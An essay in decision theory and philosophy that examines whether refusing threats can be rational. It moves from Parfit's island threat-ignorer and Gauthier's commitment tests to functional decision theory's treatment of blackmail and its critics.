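If the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, Samin advises him never to give in. Following that advice again exposes him to all the harm that the threatener's forgetting can cause. A target who can even roughly estimate what the threatener stands to lose would usually do better to refuse with a cautiously chosen probability.

Samin says that the target should respond in the same way to a "stone", a player whose behavior is fixed whatever the target does. One commenter objected that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder, which gives people a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that the target should swerve for natural boulders, but not for boulders that someone created to make the target swerve. This is the distinction between accidental and chosen forgetting, and it has the same problem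 when the target cannot tell how the boulder got there.

Another commenter questioned whether the argument favors targets at all. A target gains by fixing his policy in advance so that threateners adapt to it, but a threatener has the same reason to fix his. Samin's calculation shows that threatening is a mistake for someone who adapts to the target's odds of refusing, but not why the threatener should be the one to adapt.

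Proposers can also exploit random refusal by making repeated offers. Samin calculated that if a responder who refuses an unfair first offer will still accept a fair second one, a proposer can get about $7 on average. The proposer offers a 9:1 split, which the responder accepts about half the time, and then offers 5:5 if the responder refuses. Samin suggests rejecting all first offers from proposers who do this, explaining the policy to them, and making the random draw only on their final offer. A target of threats likewise needs to make one draw and stick to it. Otherwise, a threatener can withdraw a refused threat and repeat it an hour later, and the target will soon give in.

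One of several comments about ordinary law enforcement warns readers against ignoring a lender who says he will repossess their house unless they pay the mortgage. Samin agreed that this is not a threat if the lender would want to repossess the house anyway. In Parfit's terms it is a warning, and the formula leads to the same conclusion. If the lender loses nothing by repossessing, g / (g + k) equals 1, and if he profits from it, no probability of refusal, however high, will deter him.

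Criminal punishment is less clear, because imprisoning someone is expensive and the state does it partly to influence other people. Samin claimed that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter people. A commenter answered that even a clever person should take it seriously, because the state still has good reason to punish them as an example to others. The mafia that kills one shopkeeper to frighten the rest has the same kind of reason. If the effect on others makes it worthwhile to follow through, both the state and the mafia are giving warnings by Parfit's definition, and one person's policy of refusing will stop neither.

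Samin also uses fairness to separate the cases, and says taxes are somewhat like threats but not clearly unfair. But people disagree about what is fair, so a target who refuses whatever he considers unfair will sometimes refuse people who are sure they are only enforcing their rights. Random refusal at least makes such mistakes less harmful. A borrower who mistakes the lender's warning for a threat will lose his house if he always refuses, but will probably keep it if he refuses one demand in a thousand.

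## Whether the fatal refusal is rational

Anyone who commits to refusing threats, whether always or once in a thousand times, may one day have to refuse when he would do far better to give in. Parfit thinks it would then be irrational to refuse, even if it was rational to make the commitment. Gauthier argued for more than twenty years that an act can be rational because the disposition or commitment behind it is rational. He came to accept that some commitments are too disastrous to keep, but he never fully accepted Parfit's view.

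### Rational irrationality

Parfit judges the man on the island by the Self-interest Theory, on which an act is rational if the person can expect it to be best for himself. Becoming a threat-ignorer is rational because the man can then expect to be free, but later refusing to hand over the coconut is irrational because he can expect to die. These verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts at different times. Parfit uses the term "rational irrationality" for cases like this, where a person has good reason to make himself behave irrationally later.

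To defend the refusal, we need a principle that connects it to the earlier change. *Reasons and Persons* considers several. According to one, which Parfit labels G2, if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational. The man on the island went to a hypnotist to acquire such a belief, so if G2 were true, his refusal would be rational. According to a similar principle about motives, if it is rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it cannot be irrational to act on it.

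Parfit rejects both principles. In his later essay he imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. People would have good reason to acquire this belief, but it would still be false. One person might also benefit from holding some belief about rationality while another benefits from holding the opposite, and they could not both be right.

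Gauthier agrees that a useful belief about rationality can be false, and he does not rely on G2 as it stands. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, explains why. A man given to wishful thinking may do well to follow a rule that makes him discount his hopes, but the rule only corrects for a weakness and does not determine which acts are rational. Gauthier therefore limits his claim to people without such weaknesses. He holds that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that follow from them. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle.

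In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier used the Inheritance Principle mainly to show that it is rational to keep promises. Like Parfit's stranded driver, people whose intentions are visible to others are likely to do better overall if they are trustworthy. Trustworthiness is therefore a rational disposition, and by the principle it is rational to keep a promise even at a loss. The same reasoning applies to a disposition to ignore threats. When Parfit pointed out that the man on the island would then be rational to let himself be blown up, Gauthier wrote "We are unmoved" and accepted the conclusion.

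On Darwall's reading, Parfit starts with an aim, that one's life should go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it, so he has no reason to expect the verdicts to match. Gauthier starts with an ideally rational person and calls an act rational if that person would be disposed to choose it. But Gauthier also defines this person as someone whose dispositions get him as much as possible of what he wants. Darwall asks why serving that aim should make a person rational but not an act. On the island, the target serves it by handing over the coconut.

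### Two farmers and a glass of toxin

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) sets out a revised view, beginning with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both farms together. The neighbor will help first only if he expects help in return, but the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and doesn't care what happens to the neighbor. Once his own crops are in, he has nothing to gain by helping. If he always does whatever has the best consequences from that point on, he knows he won't return the help. He is also a poor liar, so he can't convince the neighbor that he will, and he harvests alone.

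Gauthier concludes that the farmer has been reasoning badly. The farmer's best available plan is to promise help sincerely and then give it. He would do even better to promise sincerely and then not help, but he can't plan to do that, because a promise he intends to break is not sincere.

Some promises are too foolish to keep. Gauthier imagines someone who promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may break the promise. Another man offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If it is worth more than $100 to him, he should pay, even if he could avoid paying. He offered too much, but he is still better off than if he had offered nothing. Nobody would sell to him if he paid only when he thought he had made the best possible offer.

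Under the resulting test, a person compares, when the time comes to act, how well his life will go if he keeps the commitment with how well he could have expected it to go if he had never made one. He should keep the commitment if doing so leaves him at least as well off, and otherwise he should do whatever is now best for him.

Gauthier also applies the test to the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A wealthy researcher who is very good at detecting intentions will put a million dollars into someone's bank account at midnight if he believes that this person intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make the drinker miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on the intention, so by eight o'clock nothing the person does can affect it. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational. But someone who knows in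 advance that he will have no reason to drink can't sincerely intend to, so he doesn't get the million. Gauthier thinks he should form the intention and then drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

In support, Gauthier points out that a sensible person would let himself be strapped to a couch all night, with a tube in his mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight, if that was the only way to convince the researcher. Deciding to drink would get him the same money with less discomfort. That is a good reason to want to be able to decide this, but Kavka could agree that the straps are worth it and still think it irrational to drink without them. MacIntosh (2013) makes this point about a machine that retaliates automatically in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. Only setting up the machine has to be rational,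 because nobody chooses what happens afterwards.

Gauthier's deeper complaint is that, on Kavka's view, a rational person has to get around his own rationality to get the million. Parfit doesn't think this counts against a theory of rationality. As Gauthier accepts, someone could also be rewarded for reasoning badly about facts, and nobody would conclude that the reasoning was good.

Threats do worse than promises on Gauthier's test. In another of his stories, two farms share a lane to the public road. The owner of the farther farm decides to stop helping with repairs, since the nearer farmer needs the lane anyway and will maintain it alone. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall apart. If the threat fails, he can do all the repairs himself, as he would have done without the threat, or carry out the threat and have no usable lane. He would be worse off without the lane, so carrying out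 the threat is irrational.

Someone who has to carry out a threat has failed to get what he wanted from making it, and so has a threat-ignorer who has to refuse, since both committed themselves in the hope of never having to act. A man who keeps his promise to help with a harvest, by contrast, has already received what he wanted from making the promise.

### Retaliation after deterrence has failed

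Nuclear deterrence was the most important commitment of this kind. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* describes a defender who tries to prevent an unjust attack by intending to retaliate, although retaliating might be wrong after the attack. David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) adds that idle threats may not be enough. The defender may have to make himself disposed to retaliate, knowing that retaliating would only add useless harm.

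In 1984 Gauthier argued that if forming the intention to retaliate is rational, so is acting on it when deterrence fails. Lewis agreed that the intention could be rational but denied that this made the retaliation rational. Gauthier replied that people who accept a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires.

Parfit sides with Lewis. A deterrent policy requires an intention to retaliate, but if the policy succeeds nobody retaliates, so retaliation can't be necessary to its success. He compares retaliation to an unwelcome side effect. If we accept a policy despite its side effects, we accept an arrangement under which they occur, but we don't have to think they are good. I find this argument convincing, though limited.

 

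Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out a related criticism of the people who run such a policy. If retaliation would be irrational, those who are ready to retaliate must fail to see that it is, and so must be irrational themselves. Parfit's islander fits this description, since he needed a hypnotist to make him believe in refusing.

By 1994 Gauthier had given up his own defense of retaliation, which he admitted was somewhat embarrassing. He had previously held that a person whose threat has failed should carry it out if her calculation in making it was sound, given what she knew then. He now thought that this ignores what she has learned since, namely that the threat failed and has left her worse off than if she had never made it.

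MacIntosh has a good reply to part of this, which is that losing a bet at favorable odds doesn't show that the odds were bad. If the threatener on the island forgets in 1% of periods, the target knew from the start that this could happen, and a single lapse gives him little reason to think the true figure is higher. But this only defends the target's decision to make the commitment. MacIntosh himself says that the original odds sound lame as a reason for going through with a disaster.

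Gauthier's new test also rules out some useful promises. In one of his examples, a farmer gets 5 if neither he nor his neighbor helps the other. If both help, the farmer gets 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 6.4, so it is worth promising to return the neighbor's help. The neighbor gets 9 if neither helps, 10 if both do, and 0 if he helps and gets nothing back. If the farmer will return the help only when he is lucky, the neighbor can expect only 8, so he refuses. The neighbor would accept an unconditional promise, but the farmer can't sincerely make one, because if he is unlucky he would end up with 0 instead of 5, and keeping his word would fail the test.

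To allow for such risks, Gauthier lets people judge a whole policy instead of each promise or threat. For example, a firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating on one occasion may lose the firm money, even counting the effect on its reputation, but it should still retaliate if it will be better off than if it had never had the policy.

Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. No policy could bring enough benefits to make up for this, so a rational person would not carry out such a threat and therefore cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier accepts that this may leave her unable to prevent a serious misfortune. He still defends deterrence when the policy's benefits can outweigh the harm from its failures.

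### Twelve periods of freedom

Gauthier mentions "a policy of threat resistance" as a possible rational response to threateners. He does not apply his test to Parfit's island, but we can apply it using the earlier figures. A slave's period is worth 1, a free man's is worth 10, and a man who starts as a slave can expect a life worth 100.

Suppose the target has been free for n periods when the threatener forgets and demands the coconut. If he refuses, he dies having had 10n. If he had never become a threat-ignorer, he would have had n so far and could expect another 100. Refusing passes the test when

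10n ≥ n + 100, or n ≥ 11.1.

After 11 free periods he has had 110, compared with 111 as a slave, so he should hand over the coconut. After 12 he has had 120, compared with 112, so he should refuse and die.

It is hard to believe that one more period of freedom could make this difference. In either case, he has a future worth 100 if he gives in and becomes a slave again, and he loses that future if he refuses. Neither choice changes the good years he has already had. He also doesn't owe the refusal to anyone. The farmer who returns his neighbor's help at least benefits someone who helped him, but a refusal on the island kills the only other person there.

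The threshold also depends heavily on what would have happened without the commitment:

| Without the commitment, the target would have | Value of that life, including the n periods so far | Free periods before refusing passes |
|---|---|---|
| Died at the start | 0 | 1 |
| Stayed a slave for life | n + 100 | 12 |
| Been a slave until rescuers arrived today | n + 1,000 | 112 |
| Handed over a coconut every period | 9.9n + 990 | 9,900 |

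The test gives a sensible answer when the threatener only ever wanted coconuts, because hardly anyone on the island would live for 9,900 periods. It is least sensible when the commitment has done the most good, because it implies that the worse the fate the target escaped, the sooner he should be willing to die rather than give up a coconut.

A transparent target who reasons in this way would give in during the first 11 periods, and the threatener can see this. The threatener therefore threatens him in the first period, the target gives in, and he never builds up the free periods that would make it rational to refuse. To escape, he would have to visit the hypnotist, as in Parfit's story. Gauthier wanted a theory on which rational people would not have to make themselves irrational, but on the island they would still have to.

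The result also depends on what counts as one commitment. If the target resolves every morning to refuse any threat made that day, the resolution he made on the day of the coconut has not benefited him, and he should abandon it. If he made a single resolution years ago, he can count all the free periods since then as benefits of it. His behavior and its effect on the threatener might be the same in both cases.

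Gauthier's policy test works better when the target can survive the harm. Suppose the target loses 1 by giving in and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener forgets in 5% of encounters, and they will meet another 100 times. Ignoring threats leaves the target better off by an average of 0.5 per encounter, or 50 in all. If the threatener forgets today, the target loses 9 more by refusing than by giving in, but he can still expect to be 41 better off than with no policy, so refusing passes the test even in the first encounter. Parfit would still advise him to give in today if he could do so without encouraging later threats, since he would then be 50 better off instead of 41.

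### Three versions of Gauthier's view

Parfit wrote *Bombs and Coconuts* (finished in 1994, published in 2001) in reply to Gauthier's "Rationality and the Rational Aim" (in *Reading Parfit*, 1997). He distinguishes three versions of the view that an act is rational if it comes from a good disposition.

Version A is the one Gauthier accepted in *Morals by Agreement*. On this version, it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better. The target did believe this, so he should refuse and die. But he must actually have acquired the disposition. If it were enough that acquiring it would have been a good idea, a slave who had foolishly turned down the hypnotist should also refuse the next threat, and die without having deterred anyone.

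In his 1997 chapter Gauthier moved to version B, which requires that we still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better, taking past and future together. He thought this dealt with the coconut, since a person need not stick to a disposition that he knows has failed him. Version B is very close to the test in *Assure and Threaten*, and Parfit's answer applies to both. Suppose the target would have died earlier, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has then made his life go better even if it kills him now, so by version B he should still refuse. Parfit can see why someone who has gained from being trustworthy might keep his promises even when they become a burden, but he sees no reason to die for a disposition merely because it once saved his life.

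The refusal looks even less rational once the rescuers are on the beach, because it would then clearly be rational for the target to stop being a threat-ignorer if he could. Parfit argues that if keeping a disposition is irrational, we have no reason to think that acting on it must be rational. Gauthier couldn't object that a readiness to change when rescuers arrived would have left the target much less protected, since the threatener can't summon them.

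In his 1984 article, Gauthier argued that someone should carry out a deterrent threat that has failed because the expected value of her policy had depended on "her willingness to stick to her guns". Parfit responds "So what?", granting that her prospects once depended on that willingness but objecting that they no longer do.

Version C avoids these results because it makes acting on a disposition rational only while having that disposition makes our lives go better. The target's disposition has become disastrous, so he can rationally hand over the coconut. But version C would also let the farmer rationally break his promise. Once the neighbor has helped with the harvest, being trustworthy can only leave the farmer with a week's work to do, and he would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to leave for Florida. Parfit thinks Gauthier showed at most that being trustworthy benefits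 us while we are negotiating an agreement. It may not benefit us when the time comes to keep the agreement, unless we are then negotiating another.

Gauthier therefore had to choose between a view that can require the target to die and one that lets people break promises in secret. The test in *Assure and Threaten* distinguishes the farmer's promise from the target's commitment better than version A did, because the farmer always gains from his promise while the target may not gain from his commitment. But it doesn't distinguish them completely, since the target has also gained once he has been free for long enough.

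Parfit considers one more defense, that the target's disposition may be so strong that he cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut, and it seems odd to call someone irrational for failing to do the impossible. Parfit replies that only the target's own desires and dispositions prevent him. If everything we do has causes, this defense would make every act rational. The strength of the disposition may excuse the target from some kinds of criticism, but it does not give him a reason to refuse.

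### The armed robber

Parfit took from Schelling the case of a householder who drugs himself into temporary insanity. An armed robber is threatening to kill the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Even if the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family to reduce the chance of being caught. The drug protects the man against this second danger too, because it leaves him unable to call the police. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them.

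Everyone in the dispute agrees that the man was right to take the drug. Gauthier also said that the crazy acts were rational, because they showed the robber that threats were useless. Parfit therefore has the robber watch the man take the drug. The robber needs no further proof, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it results from a disposition that is good for the man to have. Parfit notes that even Hume required a rational person to be at least trying to achieve his aims.

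Darwall had suggested a way for Gauthier to avoid this conclusion. The Inheritance Principle covers people who follow a principle of conduct, and a man driven mad by a drug is not following any principle. Gauthier could therefore have agreed with Parfit that the man's acts were irrational. But this does not help in the coconut case, because a threat-ignorer does follow a very simple principle.

Gauthier also defended himself by saying that "rationality" was a technical term in both his work and Parfit's, so our intuitions about the robber case should not count for much. Parfit answered that he was using the word in its ordinary sense. He added that Gauthier had claimed to show that our ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken, and that Gauthier could not show this by giving the word a new meaning.

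### Coming to prefer the explosion

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, found a different problem with Gauthier's view. It is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate because of its effect on other people, but once they have acted, its only remaining effect is to make its owner do something that is worse for him. The opposite disposition is then the most useful, so by Gauthier's own reasoning the owner should switch to it and act on it. On the island, the target's obstinacy can no longer deter anyone once the threatener has made the threat, so the target should stop being obstinate and hand over the coconut. A transparent threatener would foresee the switch and so would make the threat.

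The target could prevent this by making his disposition impossible to change. MacIntosh agrees that this would work, but says it would only cause the refusal, not make it rational. Gauthier suggested to him in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapsed in this way would not be deliberating in the most useful way, because others would know his commitments were empty. MacIntosh accepts this too, but objects that Gauthier leaves the person's desires unchanged, so they keep giving him a reason to switch.

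In his 2013 article MacIntosh therefore proposes that the desires themselves should change. His main example is the leader of a superpower who wants to minimize harm to everyone, and who can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. MacIntosh thinks it would be rational for her to start making an exception for harm that she has had to threaten. If the attack came anyway, she would then want to retaliate. In his view, a fully rational person would not need drugs or hypnosis to change her desires. They would change by themselves when it was useful, as her beliefs do when she sees new evidence.

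On the island, the target would come to prefer an explosion to giving in. He would have no wish to switch back when he heard the threat, and refusing would be what he most wanted to do. This solves the problem of the disposition that lapses, if desires can really change in this way. But it does not answer Parfit, who was asking what would be best for the target. Darwall had already noticed the difference in 1986. A new preference can make a costly act rational if rationality means satisfying one's present preferences, but not if it means making one's life go as well as possible. With the rescuers on the beach, the target loses a future worth 1,000 by refusing, however much he wants to refuse.

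MacIntosh argues that a theory with a fixed aim of this kind contradicts itself. The target would be better off if he acquired the disposition to refuse, so he should acquire it. But refusing would be irrational, so he should not intend to refuse, and should not do anything that would give him that intention. The last step is the weak one because, as Darwall says in Parfit's defense, acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts. A person can have good reason to acquire a disposition, for example by visiting the hypnotist, even though acting on it would be irrational.

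MacIntosh's theory treats different kinds of ignorance differently. His superpower leader wants to retaliate only against an enemy whom her threat could have made less likely to attack. If she learns that her intentions could not have influenced him, she has no reason to retaliate. A target with similar desires would give in to a newcomer who landed with a bomb and could not have known about the commitment, but he would refuse his old master, who had known about it and left him alone for years before forgetting it.

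## A blackmail letter and decision theories that choose policies

Parfit and Gauthier disagreed about whether a useful disposition can make a disastrous act rational. Decision theorists have since debated much the same question using a story in which a blackmailer predicts how her target will respond before she decides whether to threaten him. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that the target should refuse to pay even after he receives the letter. On their view, refusing is rational without a hypnotist, drug or binding promise.

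### The letter

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a computer program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. It sends the target a letter saying that it will publish the information unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that he would pay on receiving the letter. At first, they suppose that her predictions are always right.

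In the notation of the basic game, c and g are 1,000, and h and k are 1,000,000. The program replaces the disposition of Parfit's threat-fulfiller, because it will carry out the threat even if the blackmailer no longer wants it to.

A target gets the letter if and only if he would pay the $1,000 demanded, so he loses nothing if he would refuse. The dispute is about what he should do if he is holding the letter, when refusing will cost him $999,000 more than paying.

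### Four ways to decide

Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that he would be most pleased to learn he had chosen. Under causal decision theory, he should choose the act with the best effects. The two theories usually agree, and here a target who follows either one pays. The program is already running, so refusing would cause the publication, and learning that he had refused would be terrible news.

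Updateless decision theory grew out of a 2009 post by Wei Dai, which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of their own theory. A person who follows it works out which complete policy, covering everything he might see, would have looked best before he saw anything. He then does what that policy requires, rather than choosing the act that seems best given what he has just seen. Judged before any letter arrives, a policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs nothing, so he refuses when the letter comes.

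Functional decision theory usually gives the same answer through different reasoning. Soares and Yudkowsky worked on the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes it as choosing the output of one's own decision algorithm that would have the best results, counting every place where that algorithm runs. An algorithm here is a fixed procedure for getting from beliefs and aims to a choice. The target runs one in his head, and the blackmailer has an accurate model of it in hers.

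Yudkowsky and Soares compare the target's decision procedure and the blackmailer's model of it to calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. They call this connection subjunctive dependence. The target should therefore assume that if his procedure led to refusal, her model would have led to refusal too, and she would not have run the program. He should not treat her prediction as fixed when he imagines refusing. He compares losing $1,000 with never getting a letter, and refuses.

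In their preferred version of functional decision theory, the person also chooses a policy instead of a single act. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents, and it doesn't matter for the letter.

### Choosing a policy without binding oneself

A person who follows causal or evidential decision theory can foresee that blackmailers will exploit him. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he would pay for a chance to bind himself to refuse. Against a perfect predictor, this would be worth up to $1,000 to him, the amount he would otherwise lose. But causal decision theory gives him reason to bind himself only before the blackmailer makes her prediction. After that, binding himself can no longer influence her and would only force him to let the program run.

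A person who follows one of the other two theories doesn't have to do anything beforehand, and may never have thought about blackmail. When the letter arrives, he works out what he would have wanted to bind himself to do, and does it. He could still pay, but he thinks he shouldn't.

Parfit's islander is like the man who binds himself. It was rational for him to visit the hypnotist, but Parfit thinks it is still irrational for him to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. This is close to Gauthier's claim that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is rational, although Gauthier later restricted the claim to commitments that leave a person no worse off.

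Binding oneself has one practical advantage: other people can inspect a contract or a locked safe. A way of reasoning protects the target only if the blackmailer can read it or predict the decision it will produce.

A second story, XOR Blackmail, resembles Mechanical Blackmail but involves no threat. A homeowner hears a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor then writes that he sent the letter only because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. Under evidential decision theory she pays, because paying is evidence that she has no termites. She refuses under causal and functional decision theory, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, the blackmailer creates the danger because she expects payment.

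### When the prediction is wrong

Now let the blackmailer sometimes make mistakes. Suppose she takes a refuser for a payer with probability e, and always recognizes a real payer. A policy of paying costs $1,000. A policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

e × 1,000,000 < 1,000, or e < 0.1%.

This is the rule f × h < c from the case of the forgetful threatener, with a prediction error in place of a memory lapse. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the error rate is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average and the target refuses. They add that he pays if the rate is 0.011%, but by their own figures refusing would then cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

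If she makes the opposite mistake equally often, some payers don't receive the letter, so paying costs only (1 − e) × $1,000 on average. The break-even rate falls slightly, to 1 in 1,001.

The blackmailer gains $1,000 if her target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so she should act only if fewer than 1 in 1,001 of the people she expects to pay will refuse. If half of her possible targets are refusers and she mistakes 0.09% of them for payers, about 0.09% of the people she expects to pay will refuse, and blackmail is still worthwhile. If nine out of ten are refusers, that share rises to about 0.8%, and she would lose about $7,000 per letter on average. A blackmailer who understood this would then leave everyone alone, including the payers. A refuser is therefore in most danger from mistaken predictions when few other people refuse.

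### Already holding the letter

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz explains why he found the theory unconvincing after reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He imagines someone who receives a blackmail letter and can escape ruin by paying $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the target is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay. Someone who would refuse would probably not have received the letter, but the target already has it and can no longer choose to avoid it.

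The example needs a more accurate predictor than it may seem to. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one refuser in a million for a payer. If the blackmailer mistakes one in ten thousand, refusing would cost $100 on average, and both theories recommend paying. A smaller payment makes refusing seem sillier, but it also means the predictor must be more accurate before functional decision theory recommends refusing.

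Schwarz admits that his judgment about the case proves little, because Yudkowsky and Soares simply have the opposite one and neither side can appeal to neutral premises. He therefore turns to their main argument, which is that people who follow their theory do better. He replies that this depends on whom we compare. Suppose a million payers and a million refusers each come to the attention of the blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time:

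| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| Total loss | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| Average loss per person | $1,000 | $900 |
| Average loss per letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare losses per person, and by that measure refusers do slightly better. Schwarz thinks it is better to compare how people do in a given situation, however they got there, and by that measure payers do a thousand times better. He agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would consider its whole life. But he doesn't think this settles which choice is rational, and which agent the engineer should build would depend on its environment. If somebody set out to punish followers of functional decision theory, building such an agent would be a mistake.

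Yudkowsky and Soares accept this last point, and claim only that their theory does best in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what people do and not on how they reach their decisions. They also say they have no satisfactory formal definition of fairness. Schwarz doubts that anyone could define fairness in a way that favored their theory without assuming that the theory is right.

He also suggests making an agent proud so that it resists blackmail. If a man would rather ruin his blackmailer than give in to her, causal decision theory gives him a reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. Like MacIntosh's leader, whose desires change when she makes a threat, he does what he most wants.

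In another of Schwarz's cases, functional decision theory's recommendation depends on more than a person's own disposition. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he thinks that his father followed functional decision theory and faced the same choice. If the theory recommended childlessness, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so the theory recommends that he have children. Schwarz sees no sense in which people who follow the theory do better in this case, since each of them leads a miserable life.

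### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case with a far smaller chance of error. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him to predict his choice. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted he would take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. She left a note saying she predicted he would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. He is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

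Causal and evidential decision theory both imply that he should pay $100 and live. Functional decision theory implies that he should take the left box, because if his procedure led to "left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and there would be no bomb.

The arithmetic is the same as for the letter. Always taking the right box costs him $100 each time, while always taking the left one kills him once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless he values his life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill makes this policy very attractive but asks about the one case in which it kills the person who follows it.

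MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When a person is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring him, he should choose the act that brings him the most. Someone who takes the left box violates this principle, because he knowingly burns to save $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect it.

### What defenders can answer

Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave a person worse off. Suppose a predictor bets $2 against a person's $1 on a fair coin, but if the predictor loses, he pays only if he predicts that the person would have paid after losing. A person who has just lost is certain that paying will leave him $1 poorer, so by Guaranteed Payoffs he should refuse. But someone who would refuse can never collect when he wins, while someone who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. Parfit could accept this and say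 that paying is irrational even though it is useful to be someone who pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal instead to a version of Parfit's stranded driver case, in which a man will die in the desert unless a passing driver believes his promise to pay her $1,000 in the city. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. According to both causal and evidential decision theory, he should keep his money once he is safe, so she would leave him to die. Many people think he should pay even though paying can no longer affect his rescue, just as Schwarz's target can no longer avoid the letter by refusing. The comparison is imperfect, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly recognize, because people may think the man owes something to the woman who saved his life, while a blackmailer's target has no such debt as a reason to refuse.

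A defender quoted in the comments on Schwarz's essay argues that someone reading the letter can't assume he is the real target. He might be a hypothetical person the blackmailer imagines to make her prediction. If he would refuse, he is probably hypothetical, since real refusers hardly ever get letters. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

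In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) criticize causal decision theory using a case where they think its advice is clearly wrong. Death tells a man that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already decided where to look, based on a perfect prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, or he can climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus, he can talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him, so dying there leaves him $500 better off than dying in either city.

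If he treats Death's location as fixed, Olympus is worse than either city wherever Death is. Under causal decision theory, he therefore goes to one of the cities, where he dies and gets nothing. Under functional decision theory, he climbs Olympus, where he also dies but is $500 better off. Levinstein and Soares conclude that a person should treat an accurate prediction as changing with his choice.

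This supports half of the case for refusing the blackmailer. The man in Damascus doesn't know where Death will be when he chooses, but the target already has the letter. Someone who follows evidential decision theory climbs Olympus and still pays the blackmailer. To defend refusal, we also have to show that the target should set aside what he has seen, and the case of the driver in the desert supports that better than Olympus does.

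The theory also requires the target to ask what would follow if his procedure gave a different answer. Critics object that a fixed mathematical procedure can't give a different answer, any more than 6288 + 1048 can equal a different number. Schwarz says we have no good account of what would be true if something mathematically impossible were true, and MacAskill calls the theory a promissory note. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that people rarely need to suppose anything impossible. A target who doesn't know exactly which procedure he uses can ask what would follow if whatever procedure he uses led him to refuse. He might have used a different procedure, so he isn't supposing anything impossible. The harder version of the problem arises mainly for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and Kocurek thinks it can be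 solved too. He prefers causal decision theory himself, and leaves for later whether functional decision theory's strange verdicts are right.

### What the islander should do

According to causal and evidential decision theory, Parfit's islander should hand over the coconut, because he will die if he refuses. According to the other two theories, what he should do depends on whether the threat he faces depended on his policy.

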